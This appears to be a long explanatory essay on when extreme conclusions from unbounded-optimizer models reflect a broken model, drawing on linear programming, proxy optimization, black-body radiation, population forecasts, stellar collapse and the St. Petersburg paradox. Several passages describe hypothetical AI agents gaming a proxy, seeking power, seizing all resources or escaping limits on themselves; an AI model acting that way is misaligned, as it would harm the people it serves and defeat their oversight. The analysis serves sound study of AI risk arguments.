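# When arguments about unlimited optimizers point to a broken model

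## What does it mean to push an optimizer to its limit?

Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) start with an imagined agent that pursues a goal without limit, and end with the agent doing something extreme. It stakes everything on a tiny chance of an enormous prize, or wrecks the thing its designers cared about while scoring perfectly on their measure of it, or takes control of every resource within reach. These are limit arguments, which derive a conclusion by letting some quantity grow without bound, such as the agent's power, the size of the prizes or the range of its options. Physicists and economists argue this way too. Sometimes the extreme result is correct, but sometimes it arises only because the modeler left something out.

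A factory planning problem is a simple example of the second possibility. Linear programming chooses quantities to maximize a total, such as profit, when the total and all the limits are straight-line formulas. LINDO's *Lingo Textbook 5th Edition*, from a company that sells optimization software, describes a factory that makes two products, Astros at $20 profit each and Cosmos at $30. The factory can make at most 60 Astros and 50 Cosmos. It has 120 hours of labour, and an Astro takes one hour and a Cosmo two. The best plan is 60 Astros and 30 Cosmos, for a profit of $2,100. Without the labour limit and the limit on Cosmos, the factory could always add $30 by making another Cosmo, so there is no best plan, and the software stops with the message "unbounded solution".

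People who get this message conclude that the model is wrong, not that the factory can earn infinite money. LINDO says the realistic conclusion is a forgotten constraint or a bad typing error, and its *LINGO 18.0 Users Manual* tells users to make sure they have entered every constraint. Williams (2013), in *Model Building in Mathematical Programming*, calls a correctly formulated unbounded model "very unlikely" and says the missing constraints are often physical ones so obvious that the modeller forgot them, such as a product's need for raw material. The profit formula can also be wrong. GAMS's *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020), a guide from another software firm, lists diminishing returns among the things modellers omit. For example, a real factory that floods the market has to cut its price.

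A standard way to find the fault is to replace infinity with a finite ceiling and see what happens to the answer. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Fixing Improperly Working Models*, do this for a model that buys an input for $1 and sells the product for $3. With a ceiling of 100,000 units, the best plan is to make exactly 100,000. In the GAMS version, the ceiling is ten billion and the best plan is to make exactly ten billion, while another product with a genuine limit of 20 units stays at 20. The first product's output equals whatever ceiling the modeller sets, so it doesn't show how much the factory could sell.

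Still, "look for the forgotten constraint" is only a rule of thumb, and Williams allows an exception. Every linear programme has a companion problem called its dual. If a plan is impossible, the dual of the problem describing it can be unbounded. The infinite result is then correct and useful, because it confirms that the plan cannot work.

### Optimizers, utility and proxies

An optimizer is any process that makes outcomes scoring high on some target more likely than they would otherwise be. Chess programs and plant breeders are examples, but an optimizer doesn't need a mind or even a plan.

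The target is often a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. When an action can turn out in several ways, its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A fair coin toss that gives 10 units of utility on heads and none on tails has an expected utility of 5. A proxy is a measurable target that the optimizer works on in place of the true goal, such as exam marks in place of learning or clicks in place of interest.

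Optimizing power is how strongly an optimizer shifts probability toward high-scoring outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a number k ≥ 0 and requires an optimizer to have four properties. At k = 0, it changes nothing. As k rises, the expected score on the target never falls. As k goes to infinity, the
 probability of beating any score below the best possible one goes to 1, and the expected score approaches the best possible score.

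Their main example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which takes its name from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Let p(x) be the probability that outcome x would have had anyway, and g(x) its score on the target. Then the new probability of x is proportional to

p(x) · e^(k·g(x)),

and dividing by the sum of these weights over all outcomes makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a video site picks one of four videos, A to D, each equally likely at the start. The proxy g is how long people watch, and the true goal f is how much good the video does them. Both have invented scores from 0 to 1. At k = 1, the weights are e^0, e^0.3, e^0.6 and e^1, or 1, 1.35, 1.82 and 2.72. They sum to 6.89, so the site picks video D with probability 2.72/6.89, about 39.5%.

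| Video | Proxy g | True goal f | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 25% | 14.5% | 0.004% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 25% | 19.6% | 0.09% |
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 | 25% | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| D | 1.0 | 0.3 | 25% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| Expected g | | | 0.475 | 0.612 | 0.992 |
| Expected f | | | 0.425 | 0.461 | 0.313 |

At k = 1 both C and D have gained, but by k = 10 only D has, and the site shows almost nothing else. The proxy keeps improving as k grows, while the true goal improves slightly, then falls below where it started and approaches 0.3 in the limit. Someone who stopped at k = 1 would think watching time was a decent target, while someone who looked only at the limit would get the final outcome right but miss the early improvement. Real systems have a finite k, so their behaviour before the limit needs checking separately.

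### How much power is unlimited power?

Saying that a system has "high k" means nothing unless we know the scale of g. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that utility has no natural unit, and that multiplying all the utilities by a constant greater than 1 sharpens the resulting distribution. If the video site had scored watching time from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, k = 1 would have produced the last column of the table.

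*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a measure that avoids the problem of units. It takes the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the optimizer reached, and counts the halvings needed to get down to that fraction. Each halving counts as one bit, so a result that only one outcome in a million would match is worth about 20 bits. An infinite k, which makes video D certain, is worth only 2 bits, because D is one outcome in four. An unlimited optimizer is alarming largely because of the size of the set of outcomes it searches, and the modeller chooses that set.

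Optimizers can also take different routes to the same limit. Cross and colleagues mention one that jumps straight to a top-scoring outcome at any k above zero. It ends on video D, as the Boltzmann optimizer does, but skips the stretch in which the true goal improves. A conclusion about moderate k therefore depends on the optimizer, even when a conclusion about the limit holds for every optimizer that meets their definition.

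For language models, k is set by a choice the developers make. When they fine-tune a model, they often maximize a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty has an adjustable strength, usually written β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives the exact solution of this problem, which is the Boltzmann formula with k = 1/β, though actual training gets only part of the way there. A heavier penalty means a smaller k, so letting k go to infinity means shrinking the penalty to zero, which removes a constraint the developers added on purpose.

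### Three families of limit argument

If an agent maximizes expected utility and its utility function has no upper bound, then for any guaranteed benefit and any probability, however small, there is a conceivable prize big enough that the agent should give up the guarantee for the gamble. With the right series of prizes, a single option can have infinite expected utility, and two such options no longer have a clear order. Cross and colleagues face a related problem in their own definition. If they required only that the expected score rise, an optimizer could put nearly all its probability on worthless outcomes and the tiny remainder on better and better ones. They rule that out with the separate condition on probabilities, and all their results assume utility functions that are bounded above and below.

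Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking a goal once it becomes the target. In the limit version, the failure gets worse with more optimization pressure, until nothing of the goal is left. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Russell (2014) describes how this can happen. If the objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, since it loses nothing by doing so, and people may care about one of those others. In his words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Russell claims only that this happens often. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that the claim is likely true when the agent drives some variable to an unusually high or low value, but less obvious when the target only requires ordinary, plausible values.

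Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. An agent that proves theorems and an agent that makes steel both do better with more computers and worse if somebody switches them off. At the limit, such an agent takes all the power there is. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives the idea a mathematical form, in which keeping options open tends to be optimal. Its results apply at the limit because they concern agents that choose perfectly.

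### Three ways for a conclusion to diverge

These conclusions are divergent, meaning infinite, undefined or as extreme as the model allows, but they would result from different flaws in the model.

An infinite or undefined quantity, such as unlimited profit or infinite expected utility, is the easiest result to notice. We can then no longer use the model to identify a best plan or rank the options, whether or not infinite value could exist.

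A solution at the edge of what is allowed is still finite, and such solutions are common. According to a theorem in lecture notes from Georgia Tech, if a linear programme has a finite best value, at least one corner of the permitted region attains it. The sensible $2,100 plan is such a corner, with Astros at their maximum and every hour of labour in use. An agent that seizes all available power is at a corner too. Being at the edge is therefore no evidence of a mistake, and the question is whether the modeller set the limits correctly. Software can also return a finite but nonsensical answer without any warning. In a farm model, McCarl and Spreen deliberately enter a yield of 1,000 pounds of pork per hog, where 150 would be reasonable. The solver finds an optimum with 3.6 million pounds of pork, in which an extra acre of land is worth $2,680.

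The gap between proxy and goal can grow forever only if the proxy has no ceiling or the goal has no floor. Anyone who predicts endless divergence needs to say which of these holds in the real system, and why. In the video example, the gap between expected g and expected f grows from 0.05 to 0.15 to 0.68, then levels off at 0.70 because both scales stop at 0 and 1. A bounded gap can still be a disaster if the goal's floor is low enough.

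### Three uses of a limit argument

People also put these arguments to different uses, and this is probably the source of a fair amount of talking past each other.

People can use a limit argument to predict that powerful AI systems will behave roughly like the unlimited optimizer. That prediction requires evidence that real systems get close enough to the limit for the argument's conclusions to hold, and that nothing outside the model stops them first.

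In a worst-case test, an engineer asks what a design would do under arbitrarily strong optimization. Bad behavior counts against the design even if nobody expects optimization that strong. Cross and colleagues are mostly running this kind of test. They prove that a harmful target can pass certain idealized checks on an AI system's values, and they take that as a reason to limit optimization pressure as well as to check. Their theorems establish that such targets exist, but not how often training would produce one, so a forecast based on them needs an additional premise.

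Studying the limit can also clarify a concept. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for the vast majority of real problems, but he still wants the concept as "a gold standard against which to measure". This is an idealization, an imagined system whose properties describe a real one inexactly. It can be useful even if nothing real comes near it.

The dispute over AI is mostly about prediction. One side holds that more capable agents will have more optimizing power, so the limit shows where they are heading. The other side reasons like a factory planner and takes an absurd answer to mean that the model is missing a constraint, a feature of the real system that would have kept the result finite or moderate. This reasoning is sound for factories, but it depends on knowing the factory. Williams suggests checking a model against plans that have already worked, such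 as last week's production, and notes that this is harder for a plant nobody has built yet. Advanced AI resembles the unbuilt plant. It also differs from a factory because a clever plan doesn't remove a labour shortage, whereas a capable agent might weaken or escape some of the limits on itself. So for each of the three families, we need to ask when we can learn something about the agent from the extreme conclusion and when we can learn only about the model.

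## How do scientists tell a real extreme from a broken model?

A factory planner who calculates an infinite profit knows at once that the answer is wrong. Scientists often have to judge extreme results about things nobody has observed, and they have both accepted false ones and rejected true ones. The cases below, from physics and demography, are infinite energy in a warm box, infinitely many people in 2026, and a star that cannot stop shrinking. Faulty models produced the first two. The third was real, but one of the leading astrophysicists of the time refused to believe it.

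### Infinite energy in a warm box

The inside of any closed box glows faintly with its own heat, and in a hot enough box we can see the glow through a small hole. The light inside vibrates in patterns that physicists call modes, and there are more of them at higher frequencies. Classical physics gives every mode the same average energy, k_B·T, where T is the temperature and k_B is a constant of nature. Multiplying this by the number of modes gives the Rayleigh-Jeans law for the energy per unit of volume at frequency ν:

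u(ν) = (8πν²/c³) · k_B·T,

where c is the speed of light. Nothing in the law limits the frequency, so the total energy is infinite. With a ceiling on the frequency the total is finite, but it grows with the cube of the ceiling, and doubling the ceiling multiplies the energy by eight.

Max Planck's formula puts a different average energy in place of k_B·T:

u(ν) = (8πν²/c³) · hν / (e^(hν/k_B·T) − 1),

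where h is Planck's constant. A mode can take up energy only in steps of size hν. At high frequencies one step is so large, compared with the heat available, that nearly all the modes stay empty. When hν is a tenth of k_B·T, Planck's formula gives 95% of the classical energy. When the two are equal it gives 58%, and when hν is ten times k_B·T it gives 0.05%. The total is now finite, about six millionths of a joule per cubic metre at room temperature. An extra ceiling at twenty times k_B·T/h would change it by only three parts in a million.

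Radio astronomers still rely on the classical law at low frequencies, but for visible light at room temperature it overestimates the energy by a factor of roughly 10^36.

Measurements led Planck to the missing constraint in 1900, although textbooks often say he was rescuing physics from the "ultraviolet catastrophe". He was repairing Wilhelm Wien's formula, which gives a finite total but disagreed with new measurements from Berlin at long wavelengths. Lord Rayleigh published an early version of the classical law that same year and meant it only for long wavelengths. He and James Jeans completed it in 1905, and talk of a catastrophe began with Paul Ehrenfest in 1911. Jeans defended the classical law for years, arguing that the high frequencies fill up too slowly for any real box to reach the infinite total.

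### Infinitely many people in November 2026

A population that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time and never becomes infinite. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that human populations might grow differently from fruit flies in a bottle. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping itself alive. The three researchers therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the number of people, N. If the rate rises in proportion to N, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

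They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict the fatal date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point. The fraction 0.87 does land in mid-November, but the fit had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

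The formula was accurate for three decades, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to falter only around 1993. By the middle of 2023 it predicted about 54 billion people, while the World Bank counted 8.06 billion. The date has now passed, and Cohen attributes the failed prediction to people choosing to have fewer children.

The equation has no term for that choice, but von Foerster and his coauthors had considered it. Their paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to a little over two children, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected a doomsday and was pointing toward this kind of control. The original paper's subtitle partly supports this reading, because it makes an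 infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster and his coauthors misjudged how readily birth rates would fall without a "peoplo-stat".

Scientists could have foreseen the failure by checking the growth rates the formula predicts. Although the extrapolation is only 4%, the formula gives very strange values in those last few decades. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity, so if each of them had one baby a year and nobody died, the population would grow by roughly 25% a year. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which passes 25% near the end of 2022. The formula therefore exceeds what human biology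 allows about four years before it reaches infinity, when the predicted population is large but still finite.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of N, a trick that physicists use for quantities that become infinite. If N has the form C/(t_s − t), where C is a constant and t_s the fatal year, then 1/N falls along a straight line and reaches zero at t_s. The data follow such a line from about 1700 to 2000, and it reaches zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it. Yakovenko therefore added a cutoff:

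N = C / √((t_s − t)² + τ²),

with C = 263 billion, t_s = 2030 and τ = 32 years. Long before 2030, τ hardly matters. In 2030 the population peaks at C/τ, or 8.2 billion.

Halving τ would double the peak, so the forecast depends heavily on where the cutoff lies. Yakovenko chose τ to fit the data since 2000, but those data can't be used to check the second half of the curve. The formula is symmetric around 2030 and brings the population back down to 5.8 billion in 2062. The United Nations' 2024 projections also stay finite, but they put the population that year at about 10 billion, more than four billion higher, and the peak in the 2080s.

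### A star that cannot stop shrinking

When a star like the sun runs out of fuel, it shrinks to a white dwarf about the size of the Earth. Its heat no longer holds it up. Two electrons can't share the same quantum state, so squeezing them together forces them to move faster, and their motion resists gravity. In 1926 Ralph Fowler showed how this resistance could hold up a white dwarf. According to his theory, every dead star, however heavy, would stop shrinking at some size.

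Fowler had assumed that the electrons move much more slowly than light. Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar dropped that assumption in 1930. As a star's radius R shrinks, the energy of slow electrons grows as 1/R², while the gravitational energy pulling the star together grows only as 1/R, so at some radius the electrons can halt the contraction. But the energy of electrons moving near the speed of light also grows as 1/R, so whether they can resist gravity depends on the star's mass and not its radius. Above about 1.4 times the mass of the sun, gravity is too strong for them at every radius.

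Arthur Eddington took this as proof that the theory was wrong. At a meeting of the Royal Astronomical Society in January 1935, he followed the calculation to the point where the star's gravity traps its own light. He said there should be a law of nature to stop a star "behaving in this absurd way", and he blamed Chandrasekhar's combination of relativity with quantum mechanics. In 1932 Lev Landau, who had independently derived a similar limit, had inferred that quantum mechanics must fail inside heavier stars, because they plainly exist and don't collapse. But burning fuel keeps those stars hot, and the limit applies only once the fuel is gone.

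Both men were looking for a missing constraint. Some constraints exist, but none prevents every star from collapsing completely. Many stars above the limit blow off their outer layers and end as white dwarfs. Some collapsing cores stop as neutron stars, which are far denser, but these also have a maximum mass, probably between two and three times that of the sun. Astronomers know of nothing that stops a heavier core from collapsing further. In 2015 detectors picked up gravitational waves from the merger of two black holes of about 30 solar masses each.

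An absurd conclusion is therefore not enough to refute a model. Planck had measurements that contradicted Wien's law, but Eddington had none that contradicted the limit. Fowler's moderate answer, in which every star finds a resting size, depended on the unrealistic assumption that electrons move slowly, and making the model more realistic produced the extreme result.

### Four attitudes to an infinity

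Black holes contain a further extreme that physicists still argue about. Followed all the way in, general relativity leads to singularities, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite or the path of a falling object simply ends. Crowther and De Haro (2021), in *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities*, surveyed how physicists respond to such results and found four positions:

1. Current theories can already remove the singularity, so it doesn't call for a new one.
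2. A deeper theory will remove it. For general relativity this would be a quantum theory of gravity.
3. There are good reasons to keep the singularity, and physicists should make peace with it.
4. The singularity has no significance either way.

They don't rank the four attitudes, and they think it sensible to take different ones to different singularities. The same options exist outside gravity. Ordinary facts about births were enough to remove the infinite population, while removing the infinite energy required a new theory of matter and light. Indifference can also be reasonable. Demographers don't worry that the simple population curve C/(t_s − t) gives a negative number of people after t_s.

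Looking for missing constraints corresponds to the first two attitudes, and an argument for either needs more than distaste for infinity. Crowther and De Haro give one for curvature. Suppose that the deeper theory has some characteristic length ℓ. The quantity from which physicists derive Einstein's equations then takes the form

R + αℓ²R² + …,

where R stands for the curvature and α is a plain number. Relative to the first term, the correction has size αℓ²R. It is negligible where space is gently curved, but it catches up with the main term as R approaches 1/ℓ². The original equations stop being trustworthy at that point, which comes before the curvature is infinite. An argument of this kind is much stronger than Eddington's, since it identifies the neglected term and says where it starts to matter.

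*Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (Romero, 2026) defends a related view of the theorem Roger Penrose proved in 1965. Penrose assumed, among other things, a region in which gravity bends even outgoing light inward, and showed that some light rays must end after a finite distance. For Romero, this shows that the model is an incomplete description, and a singularity is a feature of the model, not an object in space. The theorem doesn't establish that anything becomes infinite. Romero's view doesn't cast doubt on the black hole itself, because the trapped region is one of the theorem's premises. The same theory can therefore give one extreme conclusion that is true, the collapse, and another that probably marks the theory's limits, so we have to judge each conclusion separately.

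### Is there anything at the limit?

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes two ways of reasoning about a limit. An approximation is only an inexact description of the real system, while an idealization introduces a second system to stand for it. For a stone falling through thin air, the formula v = gt (speed equals gravitational acceleration times time) is an approximation. A stone falling in a vacuum is an idealization, and the formula describes that stone's fall exactly.

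We can always turn an idealization into an approximation by keeping the formula and dropping the imaginary system, but the reverse doesn't always work. The exponential law for a colony of bacteria gets more accurate as the colony grows, because rounding to whole bacteria matters less. But the law doesn't usefully describe a colony of infinitely many bacteria, because the equation then reduces to infinity equals infinity.

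Norton uses three growing bodies to show what can go wrong. Each starts as a sphere of radius 1, and he tracks its ratio of surface area to volume.

- A capsule is a cylinder of radius 1 and length a with a half-sphere on each end. Its ratio is (2πa + 4π)/(πa + 4π/3), which approaches 2 as a grows. The capsule turns into an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is also 2.
- A sphere that grows in all directions has the ratio 3/r at radius r, which approaches 0. But no infinite sphere exists. All its points would have to be infinitely far from the centre, and every point in space is a finite distance away.
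- An ellipsoid is a sphere stretched in one direction, until it reaches a distance a from its centre. For large a its area is close to π²a and its volume is 4πa/3, so the ratio approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. The ellipsoid also turns into the infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2.

| Size (a or r) | Capsule | Sphere | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.12 | 0.3 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 0.03 | 2.36 |
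| Limit of the ratios | 2 | 0 | 2.36 |
| Ratio of the infinite body | 2 | no such body | 2 |

The ellipsoid is the misleading case. However long it gets, it tapers from the middle to the tips, and the taper affects the ratio. But as it lengthens, any fixed stretch near the middle gets closer to a plain cylinder, so the infinite body has no taper. Someone who studied only the infinite cylinder would therefore get the ratio for long ellipsoids wrong, and making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the error.

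Bouatta and Butterfield (2012), in *On emergence in gauge theories at the 't Hooft limit*, put this into symbols. Let f(N) be the value of some property for the system of size N, and f(∞) its value for the infinite system, if there is one. For the capsule, the limit of f(N) equals f(∞). For the sphere, f(N) has a limit but there is no f(∞). For the ellipsoid, the limit and f(∞) both exist but differ. They note that the classification applies to one property at a time, so the same infinite system can be a good guide to one question but not to another.

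Norton describes a case in physics similar to the ellipsoids, a row of masses joined by springs. Every finite row conserves energy and, if at rest, stays at rest until something disturbs it. An infinite row can start to move spontaneously, violating both rules. This does not mean that a very long finite row might suddenly start moving. A perfect agent is also an idealization, so a trend among stronger and stronger optimizers need not hold for an unlimited one, and a property of an unlimited optimizer need not hold for limited ones, however strong.

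### Effects that appear before the limit

An effect may be mathematically sharp only in an infinite system. John Earman, a philosopher of physics, proposed that such an effect doesn't count as genuine if it disappears when we remove the idealization. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems* (Landsman, 2018) quotes and discusses this principle.

Boiling water seems to break the rule, because in the standard theory the abrupt jump from liquid to vapour exists only for infinitely many particles, and a kettle has finitely many. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, answers that a weaker but still striking version of the effect appears with finitely many particles, and that this version is the physically real one. The kettle has an extremely steep change instead of a jump.

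A yes-or-no question can make a limit look more mysterious than it is. One of Butterfield's examples is a function that equals −1 to the left of x = −1/N and 1 to the right of x = 1/N, with a straight line connecting the two sides. At the limit, as N goes to infinity, the function jumps from −1 to 1. If we record only whether there is a jump, the answer is "no" for every finite N and "yes" at the limit. But the slope of the line is N, so we can see the jump coming if we record the slope instead.

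Magnets are a harder case. Landsman considers a chain of N tiny quantum magnets, each of which can point up or down. For every finite N, the theory gives a single lowest-energy state, an even combination of "all up" and "all down". An infinite chain has two separate lowest-energy states, one all up and one all down. Real magnets are finite, yet they behave like the infinite chain and point one way. The effect disappears from the theory when we remove the idealization of an infinite chain, but we still observe it in the laboratory.

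Landsman's solution is to drop a second idealization in the finite model, which assumes that the chain is perfectly symmetrical and that nothing disturbs it. The energy gap between the lowest state and the next one shrinks exponentially as N grows, so in a long chain even a tiny stray influence is enough to push it toward up or down. Once the model includes such an influence, the effect appears at finite N, and both principles still hold. Landsman worked this out for a few simple models and expects it to hold more widely.

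John Q (2004), in *Paradoxes and infinity*, goes further than Earman on models of human decisions. He argues that if a result holds for every finite number but reverses at infinity, somebody has posed the problem incorrectly, because we are finite creatures in a finite universe. That is a reasonable default, but the magnets suggest applying it with care, since we can't tell from a mismatch between the finite and infinite models which of them has left something out.

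### How soon does the effect set in?

An effect can appear before the limit and still be unreachable in practice. Palacios makes this objection to Butterfield's principle in *Had We But World Enough, and Time… But We Don't!* (2018) and illustrates it with an old toy model. Two dogs share 100 fleas, and every second a flea chosen at random jumps to the other dog. In the long run the fleas split about evenly, whatever the starting position.

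The long-run result describes what we observe only if we watch for long enough. Palacios reports simulations in which the numbers were still shifting throughout a run of 100 jumps, while a run of 10,000 agreed well with the infinite-time result. If all 100 fleas start on Poomba, the expected gap between Poomba's count and 50 shrinks by 2% with every jump. The average number on Poomba is about 72 over the first 100 jumps and 50.3 over the first 10,000. A run of 100 jumps is long compared with a single jump, but it is too short for the long-run result to apply.

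For boiling water, the speed of convergence isn't a problem, because a real sample has around 10^23 particles and is practically at the limit. For some questions about gases, convergence is far too slow. Even a small sample of thin hydrogen would need far longer than the age of the universe to pass through all its possible states. Palacios therefore adds a condition to Butterfield's principle, that the behaviour must also arise at realistic values. Ideally we would have a bound on the error at each finite value, though she concedes that such bounds are hard to get even in simple models.

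An infinite limit can be a useful approximation even when the realistic value is small. Quarks, the particles inside protons, carry one of three kinds of charge that physicists call colours. Bouatta and Butterfield describe how the theory of quarks becomes simpler if the number of colours, N, goes to infinity. Physicists can then add corrections in powers of 1/N and set N = 3. This is accurate enough for some purposes, whereas in Palacios's flea example a hundred seconds is still too far from the infinite limit.

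### Five tests

These cases and distinctions give five questions to ask about any limit argument. The table applies them to the three historical cases.

| Question | Classical warm box | Population formula | Chandrasekhar's star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the limiting system exist? | No | No | Not as a white dwarf |
| Does the effect appear before the limit? | Yes in the formula, no in the measurements | Yes, until the 1990s | Yes, heavier white dwarfs are smaller |
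| How fast does it set in? | Energy 72% too high once hν = k_B·T | Impossible birth rates by late 2022 | Collapse above 1.4 solar masses |
| Does it survive when the idealization is dropped? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it depend on where a cutoff is placed? | Yes | Yes | The collapse doesn't, the final density does |

All three cases fail the first test, including the one with a true conclusion. If the limiting system doesn't exist or is pathological, we shouldn't attribute its properties to real systems. The trend toward the limit may still be sound, like the falling ratio of the growing sphere. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, since the infinite cylinder exists but is still an inaccurate description of every long ellipsoid.

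If a model predicts an effect at finite values, infinity didn't create the effect. This strongly supported Chandrasekhar's argument, which needs no infinite quantity, only a dead star somewhat heavier than the sun. Astronomers have since found a white dwarf of about 1.35 solar masses that is little bigger than the Moon, as the theory requires. But a model can also be wrong at finite values. The Rayleigh-Jeans law predicts far too much ultraviolet light at finite frequencies, and only measurements could reveal that.

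Scientists use the speed test to check whether real systems get close enough to the limit for it to matter. The test requires a scale and a rate, so it is hard to apply to optimizers, because k has no natural scale. Arguments about speed can also protect a bad theory. Jeans used one to explain why nobody ever saw the infinite energy, and his argument was hard to refute for some years.

Dropping the idealization is probably the most informative of the five tests, but it takes the most knowledge, because we have to know what the model idealizes and have a more realistic replacement. Landsman's magnets show that the crucial idealization may be one nobody had listed. The test should also apply to reassuring conclusions as well as alarming ones, as Fowler's slow electrons show.

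Moving a cutoff, as with the ceiling in the linear programme, requires much less knowledge. It shows which parts of a conclusion come from the model and which come from the modeller's choice of cutoff. Suppose some unknown force stops every collapsing star at a certain density. Changing that density changes the star's final size, but a star above the mass limit still can't remain a white dwarf. The test doesn't show whether a real cutoff exists, where it lies, or whether a capable agent could move it. A conclusion that depends on the cutoff can still be correct, like the factory plan that uses every hour of labour.

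## Does infinite expected utility show that a constraint is missing?

In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a gambling game with infinite expected winnings. In the modern version, which economists call the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss lands heads and doubles with each further toss, so a game that ends on toss n pays 2^n dollars. The chance of ending on toss n is 1/2^n, so each possible ending adds $1 to the expected winnings, and there are infinitely many possible endings. A player who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price for a ticket, even though half of all games pay just $2. But Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, discusses a version with prizes half as large and says that people will rarely pay more than $10 to play it.

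Gabriel Cramer objected in 1728 that nobody has enough money to pay the larger prizes. Suppose the bank can pay at most 2^N dollars, and pays that amount if the game goes past toss N. Each of the first N possible endings still adds $1 to the expected winnings. A longer game has probability 1/2^N and adds another $1, so the expected winnings are N + 1 dollars.

| Most the bank can pay | Expected winnings |
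|---|---|
| $1,024 | $11 |
| $1.05 million | $21 |
| $1.1 trillion | $41 |
| A dollar for every atom in the observable universe (about 10^80) | $267 |
| No limit | Infinite |

So in this game the infinity comes from a missing constraint, the bank's wealth. The exact amount hardly matters, because doubling it adds only a dollar to the expected payout. That is much better than the factory model, where output equalled whatever ceiling the modeller chose. But paying $41 to play is still a bad deal for most players, since only one game in 32 pays out more than that.

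### Why a finite bank doesn't settle the matter

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, gave a different answer in 1738. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so he measured the utility of wealth by its logarithm. Somebody with $1 million should then pay about $21 for a ticket, even if the bank has no limit.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that bigger prizes bring the problem back. If the game pays e^(2^n) dollars instead of 2^n, the first five prizes are about $7, $55, $2,981, $8.9 million and $79 trillion. The logarithm of the nth prize is 2^n, so each ending again adds 1 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. The same method works for any utility function without an upper bound, because for every n, some prize has a utility of at least 2^n.

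A finite bank would also make the expected utility of Menger's game finite. But utility can depend on things that no bank pays out, such as years of life or the number of people saved. The limit also keeps the expectation finite only if the player is certain of it. A player who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the bank is unlimited has infinite expected winnings again, because a billionth of infinity is still infinity.

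Pascal's mugging makes a similar point with finite prizes. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with something far better. Pascal doesn't believe him, but can't rule it out. If he puts the chance at one in ten quadrillion, the mugger can offer a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life, for an expected gain of 100 days. The mugger can raise the offer whenever Pascal lowers the probability, so some offer will be high enough to get the wallet as long as Pascal's utility rises in proportion to the number of happy days.

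### De Blanc's theorem

Pascal could defend himself by becoming more sceptical as the promises grow. If his probability for a promise of N happy days fell faster than 1/N, bigger promises would be worth less to him. De Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that a certain kind of ideal reasoner can't do this consistently.

De Blanc's agent chooses an action in an unknown environment. It gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis (one whose predictions a program could work out) that fits what it has seen so far. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect AI, uses a distribution of this kind. The probabilities may get very small, but they must stay above some positive floor that a program could also calculate. The proof has four steps.

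1. Put all computer programs in a numbered list. Let B(n) be the largest output among the first n programs, leaving out any that never stop.
2. B is larger than any given computable function infinitely often. If it weren't, some computable function F would stay above B everywhere. A program can refer to its own number, so we could write program number p to output F(p). But program p is one of the first p programs, so B(p) is at least F(p), which is a contradiction.
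3. For each program that stops, we can build a hypothesis that fits all the agent's observations and in which the action leads to a utility at least as large as the program's output. (The utility may be positive or negative, and only its size matters here.)
4. One divided by the probability of these hypotheses grows no faster than some computable function, and B beats that function infinitely often. For infinitely many hypotheses, probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't settle down to a finite value.

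The reason, roughly, is that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Writing 10^(10^10) takes only a few symbols. If including it makes a hypothesis 50 bits longer, and the agent's prior (the probabilities it starts with) halves with every bit, the hypothesis becomes about a quadrillion times less probable, while the promised prize gains ten billion zeros.

A bounded utility function always has a finite expected value. For a computable utility function and a prior of this kind, expected utility converges only if the function is bounded.

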